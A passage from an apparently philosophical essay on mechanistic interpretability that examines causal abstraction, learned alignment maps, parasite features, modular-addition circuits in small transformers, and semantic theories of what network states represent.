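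Under some translations, an algorithm can also count as an abstraction of a system that doesn't seem to carry out the algorithm's steps. Suppose a circuit for the pairs task has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D₂ is the whole answer, computed from the four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On every input, B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit.

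This requires odd interventions. To set B₁ to 1, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s rule with "does the second pair match?" Many people would deny that the circuit follows the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that it does, in a minimal sense, and think the doubt is really about how well the algorithm explains the circuit.

### Learning and scoring an alignment map

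For large networks, researchers use gradient descent to find the translation, or alignment map, usually with a method called distributed alignment search. A researcher picks an algorithm, one layer of the network, and how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will occupy. Given a base and a source input, the researcher first runs the algorithm on the base input with one variable set to its value from the source input, which gives the target answer. The method then applies the alignment map to the network's states at the chosen layer for both inputs, replaces the base input's coordinates for that variable with the source input's, reverses the map, and lets the network finish its run. Gradient descent adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, to make the target answer more probable.

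*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines the score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Researchers normally compute it on pairs they did not use to learn the map.

### Swapping shape and colour

In the shape-and-colour network, the score is the sum of a shape part, ks, and a colour part, 4kc. The algorithm for the intended task stores the shape in a variable S and outputs S. Suppose S corresponds to the shape part, and the only inputs are the two from training, the red square and the green circle. If we copy the circle's shape part into the run on the red square, the algorithm's answer would be −1. But the network's score is −k + 4k = 3k, so its answer stays at +1. Copying the colour part instead gives k − 4k = −3k and changes the answer, so on these inputs the answer depends only on the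 colour part.

The second network started from different weights and had the same losses throughout training, but it responds differently to the swap. After 1,000 steps, its score is roughly 7.7s + 0.8c. Copying the circle's shape part into the run on the red square gives −6.9, so the answer changes. The swap therefore distinguishes the two networks without showing either one a green square or a red circle. It can do this because it creates the internal state that a red circle would have caused.

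But the experimenter had to know which part carried the shape. That was easy here because shape and colour arrive on separate connections, unlike in a photograph. Suppose someone sees only the total score and labels it "shape". Swapping the total score between the two training inputs always changes the answer as the intended algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Labelling the colour part "shape" also gives 100%. A green square shows that both labels are wrong without any swap, because the intended algorithm outputs +1 and the network outputs −1. Swaps can show which part of a network determines the answer, but on inputs where shape and colour always agree, they can't show whether that part represents shape or colour.

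The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes almost the same case. A model has two inputs that are always equal, and only one affects the output, but an abstraction in which the other input is the cause passes the formal test. A commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to any such explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good account of the mechanism, even when the inputs are equal. The reply seems right, since a swap that changed only one input's part of the state would show which input mattered.

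A network may use part of its internal state even if swapping that part doesn't change the answer. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such tests can miss causes that are each sufficient alone. If a network answered +1 whenever a picture was red *or* square, changing only the red part or only the square part of its state for a red square would leave the answer at +1, although the network used both.

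The method could also test David Wu's conjecture that KataGo overcounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. A researcher would look for a part of the network's state that represents a group's liberty count, then copy its values from a position with a ring into a similar position with an open chain. If the conjecture is right and that part does represent the liberty count, KataGo should start to overrate the chain's safety.

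### A theorem that fits any algorithm to a network

A mismatched picture can expose a wrong label, but causal abstraction was also supposed to distinguish procedures that give the same answers on every input. The choice of translation is critical for making that distinction.

The roundabout procedure shows why. It checks whether shape and colour match, then reports the shape if they do and its opposite if they don't. The network has no part for "match", but we can describe its state with two new coordinates, u, the product of the shape part and the colour part, and v, the shape part itself. The product is 4k² when shape and colour match and −4k² when they don't. If we copy u from a green square into the run on a red square, v stays at k. Translating back gives a colour part of −4k² ÷ k = −4k, a score of −3k and the answer −1. The procedure gives the same answer, because shape and colour now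 mismatch and it reports the opposite of "square". The same holds for all sixteen combinations of base and source, so the network implements the roundabout procedure if this translation is allowed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is no accident of a small example. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could all appear in one numbered list, as texts and digital images could.
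2. Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for its units to match the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for the task on every input.

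Under these conditions, *any* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which copy values from runs on other inputs, including runs that already contain a swap.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countably many inputs produce only countably many states, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every state its own value in *each* coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state and so determines the value the algorithm's variable should have. The leftover coordinate keeps a copy of this information during a swap.

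A swap produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces, so the map can still send this combination to any unused state of the network. The proof picks a state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires, and Assumption 3 guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore contains, in advance, the right response to every possible swap, much as Putnam's mapping gave each of the rock's states whatever label the automaton required.

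The fifth assumption limits which claims of implementation the theorem makes trivial. If the inputs include green squares, the shape-and-colour network gives wrong answers for shape, and no alignment map can make it implement the intended task, though it can still implement every procedure for reporting the colour. Similarly, no alignment map can turn KataGo's losing moves against the ring attack into sound ones. The theorem therefore leaves unchanged the counterfactual account of which function a network computes. But unless there is some reason to forbid most alignment maps, it removes any further restriction on which procedure the network implements.

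### Perfect scores in random networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small network on the pairs task, using lists of four numbers as the objects, and compared three kinds of map. The simplest used the network's own units, another could rotate the coordinates, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network. With rotations, the two-step algorithm fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse. Researchers had taken this pattern as evidence of where the network kept its variables. But the most flexible map got nearly optimal scores in every layer, and it even scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

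The larger experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Each sentence introduces two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. But the flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and it also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the two trained models that couldn't do the task.

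These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network gives the wrong names without a swap, which breaks the theorem's fifth assumption. It can still get a perfect score because the accuracy counts only the answers after swaps, and the map can learn to select an internal state that produces the right name. Strictly, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network if the two give different answers without an intervention. Anyone who reports an interchange intervention accuracy should therefore also report the network's ordinary accuracy, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues do.

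The maps sometimes failed. For an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step, scores stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the flexible map was too small to use it. The language-model maps also had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in the maps' training.

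Even a correct alignment need not be unique. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several places in it. The shape-and-colour network has both kinds of ambiguity. "Read the colour and report it" fits all four pictures whether the variable is the colour part or the total score. This is harmless, because the total is a later stage of the same process. The roundabout procedure also fits, which is a more serious problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups alignments that give the same interpretation into one class. That deals with multiple locations, but it can't show which of the rival procedures the network uses.

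### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This excludes the roundabout procedure. Suppose some linear coordinate stood for "match". Copying its value from either mismatched picture into a red square's run would have to change the answer, which means lowering the score by more than 5k. But the two mismatched pictures have exactly opposite states, and so do the red square and the green circle. With a linear map, copying from the green circle then lowers the score by as much as the two mismatched copies together, which is over 10k. This changes the answer too, but under the procedure it shouldn't, because the green circle is also a match.

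Some evidence suggests that linear maps suit real networks. Geiger and colleagues cite studies that used them to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment and grammar in language models. They add that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. One practical reason they give is that later layers can easily use information available as a weighted sum.

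But some small networks use non-linear codes. For example, some recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored a symbol as the direction of a pattern of activity and its place in the sequence as the pattern's size. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) add in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that even if a network stores concepts as a linear mixture, reading them out can require a non-linear method when there are more concepts than dimensions. A strict linear rule could therefore miss variables that a network uses.

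Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use, because changing a variable that reads only one feature can change another feature too. For the two training pictures, we can redescribe the state of the shape-and-colour network by u, which is now just the shape part, and v, the colour part minus four times the shape part. On both pictures v is 0. Copying u from the green circle into the red square's run makes the shape part −k. Since v stays at 0, translating back also changes the colour part, to −4k. The score becomes −5k and the answer changes, as it would if shape determined the answer. In the original coordinates, the same swap left the answer at +1 because the colour part stayed fixed.

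Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this happens in language models. A parasite feature joins two directions in a network's state that operate independently, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join these directions whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first and are far enough from the point where the answer changes along the second. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

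To show the effect, they invented a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They then searched for this rule in a Pythia model with about a billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. Swapping the resulting "gender" variable strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, because the map had connected a direction that tracked the subject's gender to one that controlled the verb.

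Unlike that rule, their other case was a serious hypothesis. A published benchmark had proposed that language models carry a one from the units to the tens, as people do when they add 27 and 64. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that controlled the tens digit. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map had used. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them for addition. The researchers concede that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. A second result is harder to explain away, because they could also make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten.

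In a true case, where they aligned the subject's number with the verb's number, which the model does use, the same direction separated the inputs and changed the output. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, in the map's coordinates. Researchers can therefore compare these directions as well as check the score, although the comparison works most clearly when a variable occupies only one or two dimensions.

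Researchers disagree about whether all such findings are errors. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps could create illusions by using a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's real variables may also lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not rely only on inactive directions, and argue that the mistake is joining two things the network handles separately. But they define "separately" only informally, so deciding whether a feature is a parasite still requires some prior understanding of the network.

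### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another reply is to favor maps more the simpler they are, instead of banning complicated ones. The Pythia experiments give this some support. A flexible eight-layer map fitted the 410-million-weight model at every stage of training, including the start. One- and two-layer maps fitted perfectly only later, after the model had begun to learn the task, and linear maps came close only at the end. Early in training, the map itself seems to have done most of the computation, which the model later learned to do.

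It is hard to decide how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how to do this for probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal state. A false translation also need not be very complicated, since the one that admits the roundabout procedure needs only a single multiplication.

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that agree with independently established rules of grammar, and measuring how widely a network spreads each variable. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map before the test instead of learning it, so the map can't be fitted to the desired answers. Each variable of the simplified model is one that the original network already has. The method would therefore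 miss variables that appear only after a rotation, because it finds only those that line up with the network's own units.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept any translation as enough for implementation, but they require an algorithm that *explains* a network to predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child has learned the pairs task with shapes and faces, and really uses the two-step algorithm, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency. The maps that scored low on new names show why this requirement matters, because they had fitted their training sentences perfectly.

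The value of the test then depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The parasite features in Pythia and Llama passed tests on fresh examples of the same kind. In the shape-and-colour network, only a mismatched picture can show that the label "shape" is wrong for the total score. A researcher testing an alignment map therefore has to think of the correlate first, just as they would when testing the network's answers.

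## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers look inside networks partly because tests can't cover every input. If they knew the procedure a network follows, they could predict what it would do with a green square, or with a new kind of ring in Go. They have reconstructed whole procedures in some very small networks and parts of procedures in large ones. Far fewer studies have checked whether this knowledge predicts what a network does beyond its training data.

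### Addition on a circle

Addition on a clock wraps around, so 8 + 6 gives 2 on a 12-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

The training pairs fit the intended task, but they also fit a table that lists their answers and is no use for any other pair. The network first learned something like the table. It soon got every training pair right but failed the test, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

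To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from the weights. They concluded that the finished network adds a and b as follows, using several frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and the same for b.
2. It combines the two points with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
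3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from the different frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would separate the answers only weakly. The network mainly used the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With the multiple 14 alone, an answer that is too low by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five multiples had equal weight, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 and the right answer would score 5.

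The researchers then tested the reconstruction by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which left the accuracy unchanged.

The most useful result for predicting behaviour came from earlier in training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the losses on training and test pairs both stayed flat. But when the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss was already starting to fall. The general procedure was forming while the network still performed on the test pairs as if it had only memorised. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep because they had studied the finished network, and they had no way to predict when test performance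 would jump.

Their reconstruction recovered the procedure the network uses, which took a great deal of manual work even for a network with one layer and one task. It added no new information about which function the finished network computes, since anyone can check that by running all 12,769 pairs. The test pairs came from the same random draw as the training pairs, so they were new but not off-distribution in the way a green square is.

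### Another way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with 59 numbers and found that some of the networks seemed to add differently. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock and the different one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between two of them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of pairs that add up to 2 all lie on one line through the centre.

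| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 270° and 150° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 300° and 120° | none | 0 |

Each sum has its own line, so the network can read off the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, as in the last row. Their midpoint is then the centre, where all the lines meet, so 10 + 4 looks the same as 1 + 7. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

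The two procedures also produce different scores. The Clock's score for an answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), and the Pizza's is that score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in a network without adjustable attention (the part of a transformer that controls how information moves between positions), the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 91.4% of sums right with its three main circles and 32.8% with only one. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

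Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Researchers disagree even about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues' study and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both kinds, the sums entering these neurons formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza. They conclude that the networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats them as one procedure, an approximate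 version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14.

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues started from the first hidden layer. Whether the networks share a procedure therefore depends partly on which stages a description has to match, and how closely. Networks of both kinds compute the same function, getting all 3,481 sums right. Their procedures would matter to a user only if the network were damaged, as when the researchers removed circles.

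The choice of coordinates can also hide a procedure. Networks that learn multiplication on such a dial had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the analysis. On a dial of 7, for example, every number except 0 is the remainder of a power of 3: 3² leaves 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1, the correct answer. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding exponents. Failing to find a simple procedure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks one.

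### Arithmetic in language models

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights represents the months in a circle, which it learned from text. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding six to eight, August's number, to get 14, as in ordinary decimal addition, and then converting 14 into February. Researchers had expected it to use the circle for such questions, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours. The mechanism's features repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so one with period 10 can track the last digit of a sum.

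A researcher who stopped after finding the circle of months would have misidentified the model's procedure and looked for errors in the wrong place. The decimal account suggests looking for them in the final conversion, especially for totals that the model has rarely had to turn back into months.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found a less orderly mechanism for arithmetic in several language models. They traced the models' answers to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron can work out the answer, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a general algorithm and memorisation.

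The two accounts may describe the same thing at different scales. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 4 follows a partial rule, and its response also repeats with a period of 10. A bag of rules also isn't necessarily a shortcut. If the rules together pick out the right answer for every two-digit sum, the model computes addition on those sums, even if the rules are messy, and Llama 3.1 comes close to this. The rules may not cover every case for longer numbers, but finding that a model uses a bag of rules doesn't show where they stop working.

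### Othello, planets and chess

Researchers have had a similar argument about Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could tell from the network's internal state which squares each player held. When they changed this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions that no legal game can reach. They took this as evidence that the network had learned a model of the board.

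Karvonen, Rager and two colleagues argued in 2024 that the network works out the board with a large number of local rules, each about a few squares and the move just played. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a network can keep track of a board and still update it piecemeal. But it weakens the inference that a network that represents the board will handle any game correctly, since each local rule could fail on arrangements that were rare in training, much as KataGo's judgement failed on rings.

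In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well. A physicist would predict orbits from Newton's law of gravitation, which also gives the force on each planet, so they trained the network a little further to output these forces. Its answers were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The results were comparable for networks trained on Othello. When these networks had to reconstruct the board, they often got squares wrong but produced boards with the right set of legal next moves. That set is a correlate of the board, and the original training had rewarded only getting legal moves right.

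This experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without the procedure a physicist would use. But the extra training changes the network, so poor results on forces are only indirect evidence about how it had predicted orbits. They also aren't errors at the original task. The network predicted orbits within the training range without Newton's law, so it failed only if its makers also wanted it to apply that law to other cases.

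By contrast, the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, looks ahead to some extent rather than relying only on the appearance of the current position. Jenner and colleagues studied the network in 2024 without the search that normally accompanies it. They found that information on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on the choice of the current move. A simple classifier could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. The network handled these positions well, so the results don't show how it would behave in the chess equivalent of a ring attack.

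### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger and colleagues say that an explanation of a network must predict what happens on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to tell, without knowing the right answer, whether the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 had answered an unfamiliar question correctly.

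The researchers used five tasks. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They took an algorithm that earlier work had proposed for this task and found the part of the model's state that carries the algorithm's inner variable. They then made the questions unfamiliar in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

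Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from the run on the new question into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the copied value usually leads to the answer the model gave to the new question, the method classifies that answer as likely to be right. The assumption is that the model followed the same procedure that worked on the familiar questions.

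Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The baselines were the model's own confidence and probes trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal state.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence, best version | Probe on the last word of the question |
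|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who received the gift: names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. On familiar questions, the probe could match or beat it, for example scoring 0.955 against 0.907 for prices. The probe had evidently learned correlates of correctness that stopped working when the questions changed. Parts of the state that the model uses held up better, which is evidence that knowing a mechanism helps off-distribution.

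The advantage depends on how much researchers already know about the task. One of the five tasks was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The proposed algorithm covered little more than the multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.785. A near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy also does not guarantee good predictions. Some early parts of the state strongly affected the output but did little to predict correctness, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

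The method also has to run the model on the unfamiliar question, so it flags likely mistakes as they occur but can't be used to predict which kinds of question will cause them. And it can miss a shortcut. Suppose someone applies it to the shape-and-colour network after labelling the colour part "shape", a label that passes every swap on the training pictures. Given a green square, the network answers "circle". Copying the colour part of the state from this run into the run on a red square changes the score to −3k, and copying it into the run on a green circle leaves the score at −5k. Both runs give "circle", which matches the network's answer, so the method rates the wrong answer as certainly correct.

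This happens because the network has followed its usual procedure, which uses colour. Counterfactual simulation detects when a model departs from a procedure that used to work, but it can't show that the procedure worked only because of a correlation unless researchers have already recognised that the label is misleading.

### How complete the accounts are

Some of these difficulties would disappear if researchers could describe everything a network does. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards this for large language models, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Methods that translate internal activity into text have made better progress, but they are not yet reliable enough to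 serve as a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a post by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, and others.

The teams' current needs also influence such decisions. Lindsey explains that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their internal states is more urgent. The change of plan is therefore evidence that full accounts are hard to get soon, but only weak evidence that they are impossible.

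Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, but presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that many in the field misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that these must be untangled before anything can be studied. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network with almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

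In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test short descriptions of neurons in language models, partly by using the descriptions to predict when the neurons will respond. This is a stricter test than checking whether a description sounds plausible, but a description can fit nearly every input and still leave something out. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare second role related to tornadoes, which a study of common inputs could miss. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to know what thousands of them will do together.

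Any explanation of a network that starts from ordinary data has trouble with rarely used parts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections that look important in the weights but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components may be strongly connected but never active together on the training distribution. Removing such connections could make the network simpler and easier to interpret, but a connection that does nothing on familiar inputs may still have an effect on unfamiliar ones.

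Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful if the intermediate states it gives closely match the network's own, layer by layer, on a given distribution of inputs. This standard is stricter than matching outputs alone, but an explanation can meet it perfectly on the training distribution and fail on other inputs.

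The shape-and-colour network can show how badly. Give it two extra units, ReLU(s − c) and ReLU(c − s), and let the score be

k(s + 4c) + 2k·ReLU(s − c) − 2k·ReLU(c − s).

On red squares and green circles, s equals c, so both extra units output 0, have no effect on the score, and are never adjusted by gradient descent. Someone who studied the network on its training pictures would find the same activity as before, with colour contributing four times as much as shape, and would predict that it classifies a green square as a circle. However, on a green square the first extra unit outputs 2 and raises the score from −3k to k, so the network classifies it as a square. On a red circle, the second extra unit lowers the score from 3k to −k, so the network classifies it as a circle and therefore gets the shape right in all four pictures.

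## Semantic accounts: what the internal states represent

Researchers who look inside a network usually describe an internal state by what it represents, such as a month, a subject's gender or a piece on an Othello board. On semantic accounts of computation, a system computes only if its states represent something, and what they represent helps determine which computation it performs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor summarised the first claim in 1975 as "no computation without representation". If these accounts are right, a network performs the intended task when its states represent the intended feature, and we need to know what makes a state represent shape rather than colour.

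### One device, two logic gates

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) uses a simple device with two inputs and one output to argue for the semantic view. Each input and output voltage can be low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) or high (7–10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To use the device for logic, someone has to sort the three voltage ranges into 0 and 1, and there are two natural ways to do it.

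| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The last column is OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Unlike Putnam's groupings of a rock's states, both groupings here put neighbouring voltages together and hold for every pair of inputs. The device therefore meets the counterfactual requirement for both AND and OR.

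Shagrir argues that a physical system can implement several computations at once, and that which of them we count as *its* computation can change with the job it is doing. Something must therefore select one, and it can't be the voltages, which are the same whatever the job. Shagrir concludes that the selecting factor is, at least in part, what the voltages represent. The device computes AND if low and middle stand for zero and high stands for one, but OR if middle stands for one instead. When the same two inputs also go to a second three-level device, the two devices together can add two binary digits under the first grouping, but are just two OR gates under the second.

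Critics such as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst reply that the device computes the full function on three voltages, not AND or OR, and that choosing a gate isn't part of identifying the computation. The robust mapping account seems to imply the same, since a middle output rules out two low inputs and a 0 from an AND gate does not. Shagrir answers with two sensors that do the same job in the same way, although one of them can also distinguish an extra voltage that its job never requires. The critics have to say the two compute different things, which Shagrir thinks nobody would do. He seems right about engineering practice. But the sensors are alike in the example because they do the same job, so a critic could accept the example and say that the job selects the computation, without mentioning content.

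Another objection is that some machines compute without representing anything. Rescorla's example is a vending machine that follows a table of states for coins and drinks. Shagrir agrees that the machine implements the table and that its states represent nothing, but denies that it computes. So on Shagrir's version of the semantic view, content only selects from the computations that a system implements regardless of what its states represent.

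### What a positive score represents

The shape-and-colour network resembles the three-voltage device in that its states can be grouped in more than one way. Its score is 5k for a red square, 3k for a red circle, −3k for a green square and −5k for a green circle. Grouped by sign, the scores indicate colour. They also indicate shape, correctly for all four pictures, if we group 5k with −3k and 3k with −5k. The network's last step rules out this second grouping, because the answer depends only on whether the score is positive.

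With that step included, the network does not implement the shape task on the four pictures, whatever its internal states represent. On the two training pictures it implements both tasks, so a semantic account can select between them. A positive score could represent *square* or *red*. A red circle also gets a positive score, so the network misrepresents it if the score represents *square* but represents it correctly if the score represents *red*.

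Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which a passing fly puts a frog's brain into a certain state and the frog snaps at the fly. The frog also snaps at a small pellet. If a state represents whatever causes it, then the frog's state represents *fly or pellet*, and the frog has made no mistake. The same reasoning turns any error into a correct representation of something broader, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The problem is serious because many philosophers regard the ability to misrepresent as essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that if a representation applies to all cats and only to cats, then applying it to a dog must count as an error.

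Even with pellets excluded, *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* are all still candidates. In a frog's normal surroundings these occur together, much as squares and red things do in the training pictures. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the same question about networks, asking what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The problem of what a state represents is thus very close to the problem of which task a network performs.

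### Information, dependence and selection

Some accounts start from information. Smoke carries information about fire because, in normal conditions, there is smoke only if there is fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so. Representation can't simply be information in this sense, because representations can be wrong. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning, which allows the state to be wrong later.

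Appealing to the learning period doesn't solve the problem of the red circle. During training, a positive score guaranteed that the picture showed a square and something red. Fodor objected to Dretske that we must also consider what would have happened if other things had appeared during learning. A red circle would also have produced a positive score, so on this view the score guaranteed only *red*. The learning period therefore lets the score represent either both features or only the correlate, red, but never the intended feature, square, alone.

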